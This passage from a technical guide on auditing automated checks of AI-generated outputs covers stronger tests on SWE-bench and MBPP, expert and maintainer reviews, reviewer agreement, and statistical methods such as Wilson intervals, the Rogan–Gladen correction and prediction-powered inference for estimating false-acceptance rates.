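The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its pass rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The rank correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.82, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. An appendix gives 0.79, but the published rankings fit the higher figure. Only 8.4 percentage points had separated the first agent from the thirtieth, so moderate differences in how many patches each agent lost were enough to reorder them.

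The 19.8% is a share of accepted patches. The original tests did not accept 3,959 of the 30 agents' 15,000 attempts. If those 3,959 were all wrong and all 2,184 new rejections were correct, the original tests' false-acceptance rate would be about 36% (2,184 of 6,143 wrong attempts).

*SWE-ABS* rejected about 21 times as many patches as UTBoost. If UTBoost's 105 rejections were all correct, they gave a valid but very loose lower bound. Taking 1% as the error rate would have made the benchmark look nearly sound. The choice of model seems to explain little of the gap. When the SWE-ABS researchers replaced GPT-5 with GLM-4.7, an open model, on 50 tasks, each model's tests exposed a patch on 31 tasks, although the average fall in pass rate was smaller with GLM-4.7 (15.9 points versus 19.4).

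The share of tasks with a new rejection is higher than the share of patches rejected because each task has about 22 accepted patches, and a task counts if even one of them is rejected. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, did not have better tests. The strengthened tests rejected at least one accepted patch on 97 of 150 tasks (65%). That sample includes only tasks that some agent had solved, so the 65% is not directly comparable with the 50% for SWE-bench Verified.

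### How many of the rejections were deserved?

*SWE-ABS* describes all the rejected patches as incorrect, and for some the evidence is strong. In one Django task, a button that saves a copy of a record as a new one should appear for users who have permission to add records, even if they can't change existing ones. An accepted patch required both permissions. The new tests included a user with only the add permission, which the original tests had not.

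The main example in *SWE-ABS* is less clear. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The gold solution converts the password to text first. Twenty-five accepted patches did not, and they failed a new test in which the password was a number. In the paper's summary, the problem description does not mention numeric passwords. The conversion could be a real requirement or just a precaution by the developer, and Wang and colleagues' reviewers might well have left the case unresolved.

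The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks to find over-specific ones, and found 53 tasks with tests that encoded some detail of the gold solution. One of these tasks was to fix a crash in pytest, a testing tool, that occurred when it displayed certain binary values. The gold solution also happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters. A new test required the text to be no longer than that, so it would reject a correct patch with a higher limit.

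They call 53 in 500, or 10.6%, a "false-negative rate". This figure counts tasks instead of correct patches, so it is not a false-rejection rate. It also describes the tests before the researchers revised or removed the faulty parts, while the 2,184 rejections come from the final tests. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction. An over-specific test might reject every correct patch or none, depending on how many patches share the gold solution's detail. To measure false rejections, the researchers would need to run the final tests on patches they knew to be correct.

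The counts are a reason to make that measurement. Even after the repairs, the tests rejected 501 patches on the 53 tasks, an average of more than nine per task, compared with fewer than four per task on the other 447. The 53 tasks may have had unusually weak original tests, or some over-specific tests may have survived the repairs. Excluding these tasks gives a more cautious rejection rate of 15.2%, but that figure still depends on the inspection having found every faulty test.

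In a second manual study, two of the researchers sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. They found 47 with faulty logic, 35 with incomplete fixes, and 18 with type errors, mishandled edge cases or other faults. They had no category for patches that were correct or too unclear to judge, so the study assumed that every patch contained an error and does not show how many of the rejections were right. Wang and colleagues could not decide about two thirds of their sample, so it is surprising that this study reported no unclear cases, even though the SWE-ABS tests had been through more filtering.

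The 2,184 patches therefore probably include many that are actually wrong. The count would be a lower bound on the number of wrong patches only if all the new tests were correct, and nobody has measured how many of them are.

### Auditing the stronger tests on MBPP

Zhang did the missing step on MBPP, a simpler benchmark. In the main experiment, a small language model was trained on MBPP exercises and rewarded whenever its program passed the original tests. Zhang later ran the extra MBPP+ tests on the rewarded programs, and 2,821 of them failed. Zhang classified every failure under written rules that a person had approved, rather than counting them all as errors.

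The audit confirmed 1,342 of the programs as wrong, or 47.57%. Many of the others failed because of problems with the extra tests:

| Exercise | Problem with the extra tests | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Find the longest run of capital letters | The gold solution has a bug, so 48 of 102 tests expect wrong answers | Failures on those tests excused |
| Add up squares | Three inputs are decimal numbers, although the task permits only integers | All 97 programs excused |
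| Leave out names that start with a lower-case letter | The gold solution also has an unstated rule about the other letters | All 73 programs excused |
| Check whether brackets balance | One test uses an empty string, which the task does not cover | 60 of 81 programs excused, 21 wrong |

In the first exercise, the right answer for "Aaa" is 1, but the extra tests expect 0. A correct program has to fail.

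The confirmed share fell from 68.84% under the first set of rules that Zhang approved to 59.91%, and then to 47.57%, as Zhang found more faulty tests. Each change to the rules could only excuse more programs, so further work might lower the share again. Stopping at the first version would have overstated the number of confirmed errors by almost half.

The 47.57% figure counts each program once. Averaging over exercises instead gives about 81%, because the exercises with the most failing programs tended to be those with faulty extra tests. A few bad tests can therefore cause a large share of the rejections. This clustering also makes the 95% interval for the 47.57% wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, despite the 2,821 programs. In similar experiments with two other small models, the confirmed shares were 45% and 63%, although Zhang audited the 63% result less thoroughly.

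Zhang also tested whether a small audit before training could predict on which exercises accepted programs would fail the extra tests. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each exercise. Among the programs that passed the original tests, Zhang calculated the share that failed the extra ones and compared it with the same share during training. Across 216 exercises, the rank correlation between the two shares was 0.80, and it barely changed after adjusting for difficulty. On exercises the early audit had flagged, 45.9% of the programs accepted in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

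A score of zero in the early audit is weak evidence when few of the 16 programs pass. On one exercise, only one program passed the original tests, and it passed the extra ones too. During training, more than half of the accepted programs for that exercise failed the extra tests. The audit also predicts disagreement between the two suites rather than wrong code, because a faulty extra test will reject correct programs both before and during training. It is still useful for deciding which exercises to check first. About half of the 2,821 failures came from 18 of the 250 exercises, so a person could begin by reading the tests for those 18.

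## Having experts judge accepted outputs

When a stronger automatic check flags an accepted output, a person often has to decide whether the output is wrong, but PatchDiff's reviewers left 51 of 77 such cases unresolved. People can also catch errors that extra tests miss. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) asked professional developers to judge 189 patches written by automatic bug-repair tools. Most of the developers agreed that the patch was wrong in 152 cases. Two programs that generate extra tests together caught only 51 of those 152.

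Reviewers also make mistakes, and their verdicts depend on what the auditors ask and what they show them.

### Designing the audit

1. Draw a random sample of accepted outputs. Mix in some controls, which are outputs that the auditors already know to be correct or wrong.
2. Write down the question and the rules for answering it before anyone sees a case.
3. Remove signs of who or what produced each output.
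4. Have at least two people judge each case independently and give evidence for their verdicts.
5. Discuss disagreements, but keep the original verdicts as well as the final one.
6. Count unresolved cases separately.

The choice of reviewers matters because many requirements are unwritten, and the people who maintain a project know what its users rely on. Wu and colleagues point out that the developers in Le and colleagues' study did not maintain the projects they judged, so their consensus is an outside opinion about what the code should do.

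The wording of the question can change the verdict on the same patch. Le and colleagues asked whether each patch was "semantically equivalent" to the human fix, so a patch that solved the problem in another valid way would get a "no". A maintainer deciding whether to add a patch to the project might reject correct code because it is untidy. To count false acceptances, auditors should ask whether the output breaks a requirement of the task, and ask about style separately.

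Hiding the source of an output from reviewers takes some work. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had two experts score summaries of weather research written by three AI tools. They put all the citations into one format so that the style would not reveal which tool wrote each summary. One expert ranked the tool Codex last and the other ranked it first, which shows the risk of relying on one reviewer.

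A reviewer can usually prove that a program is wrong by giving an input, the program's output and the reason that output doesn't meet the task's requirements. A reviewer who judges a program correct has no such proof and can only record what they examined. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the decision rules, the counterexamples, the review process, the disagreements and the uncertain cases. Reviewers also need an "I don't know" option so they aren't forced to guess.

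### How often reviewers agree

Le and colleagues recruited 35 developers and had five of them judge each patch. The developers could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

| Standard of agreement | Patches judged wrong | Patches judged correct | Total (of 189) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five gave the same verdict | 95 | 23 | 118 (62%) |
| All agreed, ignoring "I don't know" | 132 | 23 | 155 (82%) |
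| A majority agreed | 152 | 35 | 187 (99%) |

Developers openly disagreed more often about patches that the majority called correct. At least one developer called the patch wrong in 12 of those 35 cases (34%). Of the 152 patches that the majority called wrong, only about 20 (13%) had a developer who called them correct. A developer may find one flaw that is enough to call a patch wrong, but all five have to find no such flaw before they agree that it is correct.

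Some of the disagreement was probably due to carelessness. Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had disagreed with a majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without telling them they were in the minority. Eight replied, and five changed to the majority's verdict. The request may have hinted that something was wrong, but asking for a second look is an easy way to remove careless mistakes.

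The share of cases on which reviewers agree can be misleading when nearly all the cases have the same answer. In *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), three students judged each of 174 patches that the repair tools' developers had already labelled correct, and all three agreed on 87.9% of them. If three people each answered "correct" for a random 95% of patches, without reading any, they would still agree on about 86%. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

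$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement between two reviewers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each verdict. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Le and colleagues' developers averaged 0.69 across pairs, which is usually considered substantial.

Adding reviewers helps if their mistakes are independent. If five reviewers are each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But reviewers can make the same mistake, as when most of the reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* accepted translations that Lean later showed to be unfaithful.

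Le and colleagues also used the majority verdicts to audit labels from researchers who had built some of the repair tools. The two sets of labels matched on 166 of 187 patches (89%), but of the 43 patches that the researchers had labelled correct, the majority of developers called 10 (23%) wrong. Those 10 were a small part of the 152 wrong patches, but they made up a large share of the patches labelled correct because wrong patches were far more common than correct ones.

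### Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four active project maintainers reviewed AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models, the newest of which was released in September 2025. The benchmark's tests had been passed by 265 of the patches and failed by 31. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the original problem. The maintainers then decided whether they would accept the patch or request changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed.

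Maintainers saw several patches for the same task, so METR spread these over separate rounds. It found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient in later rounds. The review differed from normal work in three ways: maintainers could not use the project's usual automatic tests, METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, and it asked them not to reject a patch for lacking new tests.

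METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these but rated them, on average, as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the objections were probably minor. Without these controls, readers might have blamed the AI models for rejections caused by strict or inconsistent reviewing.

To correct for this, METR divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%. It reports a gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. The underlying averages follow from those two gaps:

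| Measure | Share of all AI attempts | Gap from the test pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | about 57.6% | |
| Accepted by maintainers | about 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| Accepted by maintainers, divided by 68% | about 33.4% | 24.2 points |

METR counted attempts that failed the tests as rejected. Maintainers rejected about 61% of the attempts that passed, compared with 32% of the human patches. After the adjustment, the 61% falls to about 42%, which METR describes as roughly half.

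The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject 32% of acceptable AI patches, as they did with human patches, and that they never accept a bad one. If they also accept some bad patches, the true gap is larger than 24.2 points. The 68% acceptance rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. It could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include this uncertainty.

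Only one maintainer judged each patch, so the study could not measure how often two maintainers would agree. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its large gap could be due to weaker patches or to that reviewer's standards.

### Separating faulty code from untidy code

Neither gap measures how often the tests accepted wrong patches, because maintainers also rejected patches that worked. METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

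| Main reason for rejection | Did the tests accept a wrong patch? |
|---|---|
| The patch does not solve the problem or has bugs | yes |
| It breaks other code in the project | yes |
| The code is verbose, ignores the project's conventions or has similar faults | no |
| No recorded category | unknown |

METR charts how often each reason occurred but does not list the counts. Its commentary suggests that code quality mattered a lot. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that many attempts that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially worse on code quality than the Claude models.

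The 61% is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of accepted patches that are wrong, and the real share could be much lower. The limit is not strict, because maintainers who could not run the usual tests may have missed some bugs. Recording only one main reason per patch can also hide bugs, since untidy code can be faulty too. An audit of false acceptances would need a separate judgment of whether each patch works, including the human controls. The controls would then show how often maintainers report bugs in code that the project had accepted.

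METR also tried a lower bar, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. This reduced the unadjusted gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so a good part of the gap came from patches that needed only a little more work. A small remaining bug could still make a nearly finished patch wrong, though.

The 31 patches that had failed the tests covered 27 tasks, and maintainers found a valid patch among them for only one task. This suggests that the tests rarely rejected good work, but METR did not choose these patches at random, and two larger audits by OpenAI found many tests that can reject correct solutions.

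### OpenAI's audits of benchmark tasks

For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked engineers to judge tasks and their tests, not individual patches. The engineers reviewed the 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, "did not consistently solve over 64 independent runs". At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem that an engineer reported.

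They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, although the task description never mentioned that name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy task described a single problem, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.
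- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. The audit is also poorly suited to finding false acceptances. Tests that check too little make a task easier to pass, so o3 would tend to solve such tasks consistently and the audit would leave them out.

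OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for review. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision for that review. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before seeing the automatic analysis. OpenAI sent disagreements and low-confidence cases for further review.

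| Share of all 731 tasks | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Judged broken | 27.4% (200 tasks) | 34.1% (249 tasks) |
| Main complaint was that the tests check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

Only the second row concerns false acceptances. The other main complaints were about overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading descriptions, which usually cause correct or reasonable solutions to fail. By either group's count, most of the defects therefore make a model's score too low, and OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken is weak evidence of how many accepted patches are wrong.

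The 4.1% and 9.4% probably understate how many tasks have weak tests. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal overly strict tests. A missing test may also be harder to notice than an unreasonable one, just as models reviewing answer keys noticed extra answers far more often than missing ones. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected at least one accepted patch on 65% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks sampled, although that criterion is much easier to meet than having an engineer call weak tests the main problem.

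### Quotations that match but do not support the claim

A common way to check AI answers written in ordinary language is to search the cited source for the quotation. A match shows that the quotation is genuine, but the answer may still claim more than the quotation supports.

*Evidotes* (2026) presents a system that shows readers of Reddit health posts short claims backed by quotations from research papers and other posts. An automatic matching check accepted 601 of 621 quotations, 480 as direct matches and 121 as close paraphrases. An independent doctor then judged a random sample of 50 accepted quotations and all 20 rejected ones.

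Of the 50 claims in the accepted group, 43 followed directly from their own quotation, five combined information from several sources, and two had only a weak link to the quotation. One of those two said that an underactive thyroid needs regular monitoring, but it was drawn from a discussion of a new implantable cell therapy for the condition. Of the 20 claims in the rejected group, the doctor found that 11 followed from their sources and 9 did not.

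The share of accepted citations that are wrong is therefore 4% if only the two tenuous claims count as wrong, and 14% if the five combined ones also count. At those rates, between 24 and 84 of the 601 accepted citations would be unsupported, compared with the 9 that the match rejected. The match would then have accepted most of the unsupported citations, even though most of the citations it accepted were fine. These figures are rough because they come from one doctor and 50 cases.

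The result depends even more on the definition of support in a larger study. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 medical questions and back each claim with an exact quotation from clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims, and 645 of them had at least one quotation that matched the source. A language model then judged whether the quotations supported those 645 claims:

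| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Fully supported | 244 |
| Partly supported | 399 |
| Not supported | 2 |
| Contradicted | 0 |

The share of claims counted as wrong is 0.3% if only claims with no support from their quotations count, and 62% if the quotations must support every detail. One partly supported claim was Opus's advice that a pregnant patient start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks, but the quotation did not include a starting time.

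Two of the researchers checked the judge on 70 cases without seeing its verdicts. Each agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts, but thought that 4 or 5 of the 30 "partly supported" claims were fully supported, so the judge was slightly strict. The missing evidence was usually in the guideline sections that Opus had read. When the judge searched those sections, the share of all Opus's claims with full support rose from 37% to 85%. The original instructions had asked for short quotations, and asking for quotations that covered every point raised the share from 37% to 54%.

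Experts may also accept an inference that a stricter judge would reject. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a source advised against a drug when a measure of kidney function was below 30, and a model concluded that a patient who scored 72 needed no change in dose. Two physicians accepted 82% of borderline inferences like this one, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. The rules for an audit should state whether such inferences count as support. Even then, experts are likely to disagree sometimes. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), which covers 284 pairs of statements and sources, doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on whether the source supported the statement.

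An AI tool can also quote a source accurately but misjudge the source as a whole. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked AI tools to classify 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. All 201 quotations from Codex and Claude matched the articles word for word. But of the 84 articles that experts had classed as mentioning the pattern only in passing, Codex classified 66 as discussing it in depth, and Claude classified 34 that way.

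Quotations may be more reliable when each has to support only a single value. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a system that collects facts about plants and animals. The paper reports that the quotation supported the value in all 100 sampled cases, but the author was the only judge, and the sample left out four troublesome traits that were audited separately. A second person could repeat the check without much effort, since each case consists of one quotation and one value.

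## Turning audit counts into an estimated rate

An audit produces counts, such as 12 wrong outputs among 100 that a check accepted. To estimate a rate for all the check's verdicts from these counts, auditors need to know how they drew the sample and how much chance could have affected the result.

Most of this section uses one example. A model produces 1,000 outputs, and a check accepts 600 and rejects 400. Auditors draw 100 accepted outputs at random and find that 12 are wrong. They also draw 100 rejected outputs at random and find that 5 are right.

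### Why auditors need to sample rejected outputs too

The first sample suggests that 12% of accepted outputs, or about 72 of the 600, are wrong. The false-acceptance rate divides those 72 by all the wrong outputs, including those the check rejected, and the first sample contains no information about rejections. If all 400 rejected outputs were wrong, there would be 472 wrong outputs and the rate would be 15.3%. If only half were wrong, the rate would be 26.5%, and if none were, it would be 100%. An audit of accepted outputs alone can therefore give only a minimum for the false-acceptance rate.

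The second sample fills the gap. If 5% of rejected outputs are right, that makes 20 of the 400, and the estimated counts are:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 528 | 20 | 548 |
| Wrong | 72 | 380 | 452 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The false-acceptance rate is 72/452, or 15.9%, and the false-rejection rate is 20/548, or 3.6%. The pass rate of 60% overstates the share of correct outputs, which is about 54.8%.

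### Sampling by stratum

The accepted and rejected outputs in this example are strata, groups that auditors sample separately. Each sampled acceptance represents six outputs, and each sampled rejection represents four. Auditors who pooled the 200 verdicts without these weights would find 107 wrong outputs, 12 of them accepted, and report a false-acceptance rate of 11.2% instead of 15.9%.

Weighting made a large difference in the audit in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026). Ravikumar asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, then used one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge whether each recommended item existed in a catalogue. A person labelled 201 items from a stratified sample. In the raw sample, 64% of the items were in the catalogue, but reweighting the sample to match all the recommendations raised the share to 79%.

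Stratifying can also make an estimate more precise. In the worked example, the 95% margin of error on the share of correct outputs is about 4.2 percentage points. With a simple random sample of 200 outputs that ignored the check's verdicts, it would be about 6.9 points. Stratifying helps because nearly all the accepted outputs are right and nearly all the rejected ones are wrong, so correctness varies little within each group.

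If auditors favour hard cases without recording how likely each case was to be picked, they can't correct the sample with weights. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Another language model supplied the reference labels. In a sample of 550 responses that favoured difficult ones, 32% of the flags were wrong, compared with 13% in a balanced sample of 288. The first sample was useful for finding the scorer's weaknesses, but it gave a poor estimate of how often the scorer is wrong.

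### Intervals and the rule of three

Another random sample of 100 acceptances might contain 8 wrong outputs or 17. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval works well for proportions, including small ones. For an observed share $\hat{q}$ in a sample of $n$, with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat{q} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{q}(1-\hat{q})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

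For 12 wrong outputs in 100 acceptances, this gives 7.0% to 19.8%. For 5 correct outputs in 100 rejections, it gives 2.2% to 11.2%.

The false-acceptance rate combines both samples, so its interval has to combine their uncertainty. A standard approximation called the delta method, applied to the ratio of wrong acceptances to deserved rejections, gives about 10% to 24%. The same method gives about 1.6% to 8.2% for the false-rejection rate. (These intervals are slightly too wide if the auditors care only about these 1,000 outputs, since they have already examined a fifth of them.)

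Nearly all the uncertainty in the false-acceptance rate comes from the 12 wrong acceptances. Labeling 50 more accepted outputs and 50 fewer rejected ones would narrow the interval for that rate slightly, to about 11% to 23%, but would make the false-rejection rate less certain.

An audit that finds no errors can only put an upper limit on the error rate. If 3% of a check's acceptances were wrong, a random sample of 100 acceptances would contain no errors about 5% of the time, because $0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$. More generally, zero errors in $n$ independent trials gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error. Which rate the rule limits depends on what the auditors sampled. If a check accepts none of 100 known-wrong outputs, the 95% upper limit on its false-acceptance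 rate is about 3%. If the auditors instead find no errors among 100 accepted outputs, that limit applies to the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

### Resampling by task

These intervals assume that each audited output is a separate piece of evidence. If the 100 sampled acceptances come from only 20 tasks, with five outputs each, one badly tested task could supply five of the 12 errors. Statisticians measure this clustering with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if outputs on the same task are no more alike than others and 1 if they always get the same verdict. With $m$ outputs per task, the sample is worth roughly

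$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent outputs. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 100 outputs are worth about 33, and the interval for the wrong share widens from 7–20% to about 5–27%.

Auditors can avoid estimating $\rho$ by resampling whole tasks, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw tasks at random from the audit, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original audit.
2. Keep all the audited outputs for each drawn task, and count a task's outputs twice if it comes up twice.
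3. Recalculate the weighted counts and the rates.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Crayton resamples by question in this way. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general rule of resampling the unit that matches the evaluation's design. For instance, when two models answer the same questions, the resampling should keep each pair of answers together.

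The bootstrap fails if the audit found no errors, because every resample will also contain none. The rule of three still works, but it is more cautious to set $n$ to the number of tasks than to the number of outputs. If auditors find no errors in 20 tasks, the upper limit is about 15%, or 14% from the exact formula, however many outputs they examined per task.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once auditors know a check's two error rates, they can use them to correct the pass rate of a later, unlabelled batch. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also make both kinds of error.

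Let $p$ be the pass rate, $f$ the false-acceptance rate, $t$ the share of correct outputs that the check accepts and $\theta$ the unknown share of outputs that are correct. Accepted outputs are either correct or wrong, so

$$p = t\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + (t-f)\theta.$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{t-f}.$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.600, $f$ is 0.159 and $t$ is 528/548, or 0.964. The formula gives $0.441/0.804 = 0.548$, which matches the 548 correct outputs in the table. This confirms the algebra but adds no evidence, because $f$ and $t$ came from the same table. If a later batch of similar outputs had a pass rate of 70%, the formula would estimate the share of correct outputs at about 67%.

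The correction divides by $t-f$, which measures how well the check separates correct outputs from wrong ones. When $t-f$ is 0.8, an error of 1 percentage point in the pass rate becomes 1.25 points in the corrected rate. When $t-f$ is 0.1, it becomes 10 points. A small $t-f$ also magnifies errors in $f$ and $t$, so the corrected rate can be less accurate than the raw pass rate when the check is poor.

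### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, does not need $f$ or $t$. Auditors label a random sample of all outputs, measure how far the check's pass rate in that sample differs from the true share of correct outputs, and subtract the difference from the pass rate in the large unlabelled set. With $Y_j = 1$ if audited output $j$ is correct, $\hat{Y}_j = 1$ if the check accepts it, and $m$ audited outputs, the estimate is

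$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j).$$

In the worked example, wrong acceptances make up 7.2% of all outputs and undeserved rejections 2.0%. The check therefore overcounts correct outputs by 5.2 points, and $60 - 5.2 = 54.8$. (The example sampled by stratum, so this calculation uses the weighted counts.)

A refinement called PPI++ sets how much the estimate relies on the check. If the check's verdicts are only weakly correlated with correctness, PPI++ gives them little weight and uses mostly the labels.

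Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods for language models that judge answers as right or wrong. They proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and their simulations agreed. They also showed that PPI++, with its best setting, is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no verdicts under their assumptions. For a sense of scale, suppose auditors label 200 outputs at random and leave 800 unlabelled, with the error rates of the worked example. Chen and colleagues' variance formulas then give these margins of error for the share correct in the wider population of outputs:

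| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| The 200 labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.4 points |
| PPI | ±5.4 points |
| PPI++ with its best setting | ±4.7 points |

Even with a fairly good check, the Rogan–Gladen correction adds little to what the labels alone provide. Its main advantage is that auditors can reuse $f$ and $t$ on a new batch without labelling any of it, as long as the rates still apply. PPI needs labels from each new batch or model. It also estimates only the share of correct outputs, so anyone who wants the false-acceptance rate still has to work out the four counts.

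A third approach may do better when there are few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that best explain all the data. It keeps each error rate within a 75% interval calculated from the labels, to rule out implausible values. This can introduce some bias but reduces the variance. The mean squared error, which counts both, was up to about 9% lower than with the other methods that did not use strata. A stratified version, which grouped outputs by the judge's confidence, did up to about 30% better than the strongest alternative. The largest gains came mostly when labels were scarce.

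### When the correction breaks down

The Rogan–Gladen formula can give impossible values. When Ravikumar used it to correct the share of recommended films that the judge had called missing from the MovieLens catalogue, three of the four corrected values were below zero. Ravikumar attributes this to having only three labelled films that really were missing. Three labels are too few, because even if the judge identified all three, the Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 44% to 100%.

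The published error rates suggest a second cause. They imply that the judge made one mistake on 43 labelled films, calling one of the 40 genuine titles missing. That is a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, but the judge had called only 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7% of the four models' recommendations missing. Subtracting 2.5% makes three of these rates negative. One mistake in 40 is too little evidence for correcting rates this small, and setting the negative values to zero would hide this problem.

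A correction can also give a value that is possible but too uncertain to use. Crayton compared how often models made unsupported claims after a neutral follow-up question and after one that insisted the invented thing existed. The difference was 11.3 percentage points according to the automatic scorer's labels. Correcting this difference with error rates from 48 responses per prompt gave 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling the responses directly gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

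If a check never rejects anything, no correction is possible, because $p = t = f = 1$ and the formula becomes $0/0$. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The rule of three does not help here, because zero flags in 100 conversations puts an upper bound on how often the gate raises a flag, not on how often the agent makes a mistake.

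The gate's verdict depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed conditions. A language model also reviewed the conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220, but the gate never used these notes. Auditors would need to label some conversations themselves or measure the error rates of the notes.

When a gate flags some cases, the estimated defect rate can depend heavily on a false-alarm rate that nobody has measured. Zhang and colleagues describe a gate that catches 20% of defects and flags 10% of all cases. The true defect rate is 50% if the gate never flags a good case, but 33% if it flags 5% of good cases.

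### SALUS and the errors in database benchmarks

*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how many gold queries are wrong in two text-to-SQL benchmarks, BIRD and Spider. A wrong gold query can make the benchmark accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. The SALUS system has four language models write a query for each question. It compares these queries and their results with the gold query, learns which model to trust on which kind of query, and flags gold queries as wrong.

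To measure SALUS's own error rates, they labelled 200 random tasks from each benchmark version by hand:

| Benchmark version | Flagged by SALUS | Wrong gold solutions caught | Sound ones flagged | Corrected error rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, earlier version | 42.8% | 91% | 11% | 39% (33–45%) |
| BIRD, November 2025 | 37.2% | 86% | 9% | 37% (30–43%) |
| Spider | 31.4% | 93% | 9% | 27% (21–33%) |

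For Spider, the calculation is $(0.314 - 0.09)/(0.93 - 0.09) = 0.27$. In the November 2025 version of BIRD, the false flags and the missed errors nearly cancel, so the correction hardly changes the result.

The two BIRD rows show why SALUS's error rates need to be measured again when a dataset changes. The BIRD team had corrected some gold queries for the new version, and the share SALUS flagged fell by almost 6 points. If Zhou and colleagues had reused SALUS's error rates from the earlier version, they would have estimated that errors fell from 39% to about 32%. But SALUS caught a smaller share of the errors in the new version, perhaps because the corrections had removed the obvious ones. With the new error rates, the estimate fell by only 2 points, well within the margin of error.

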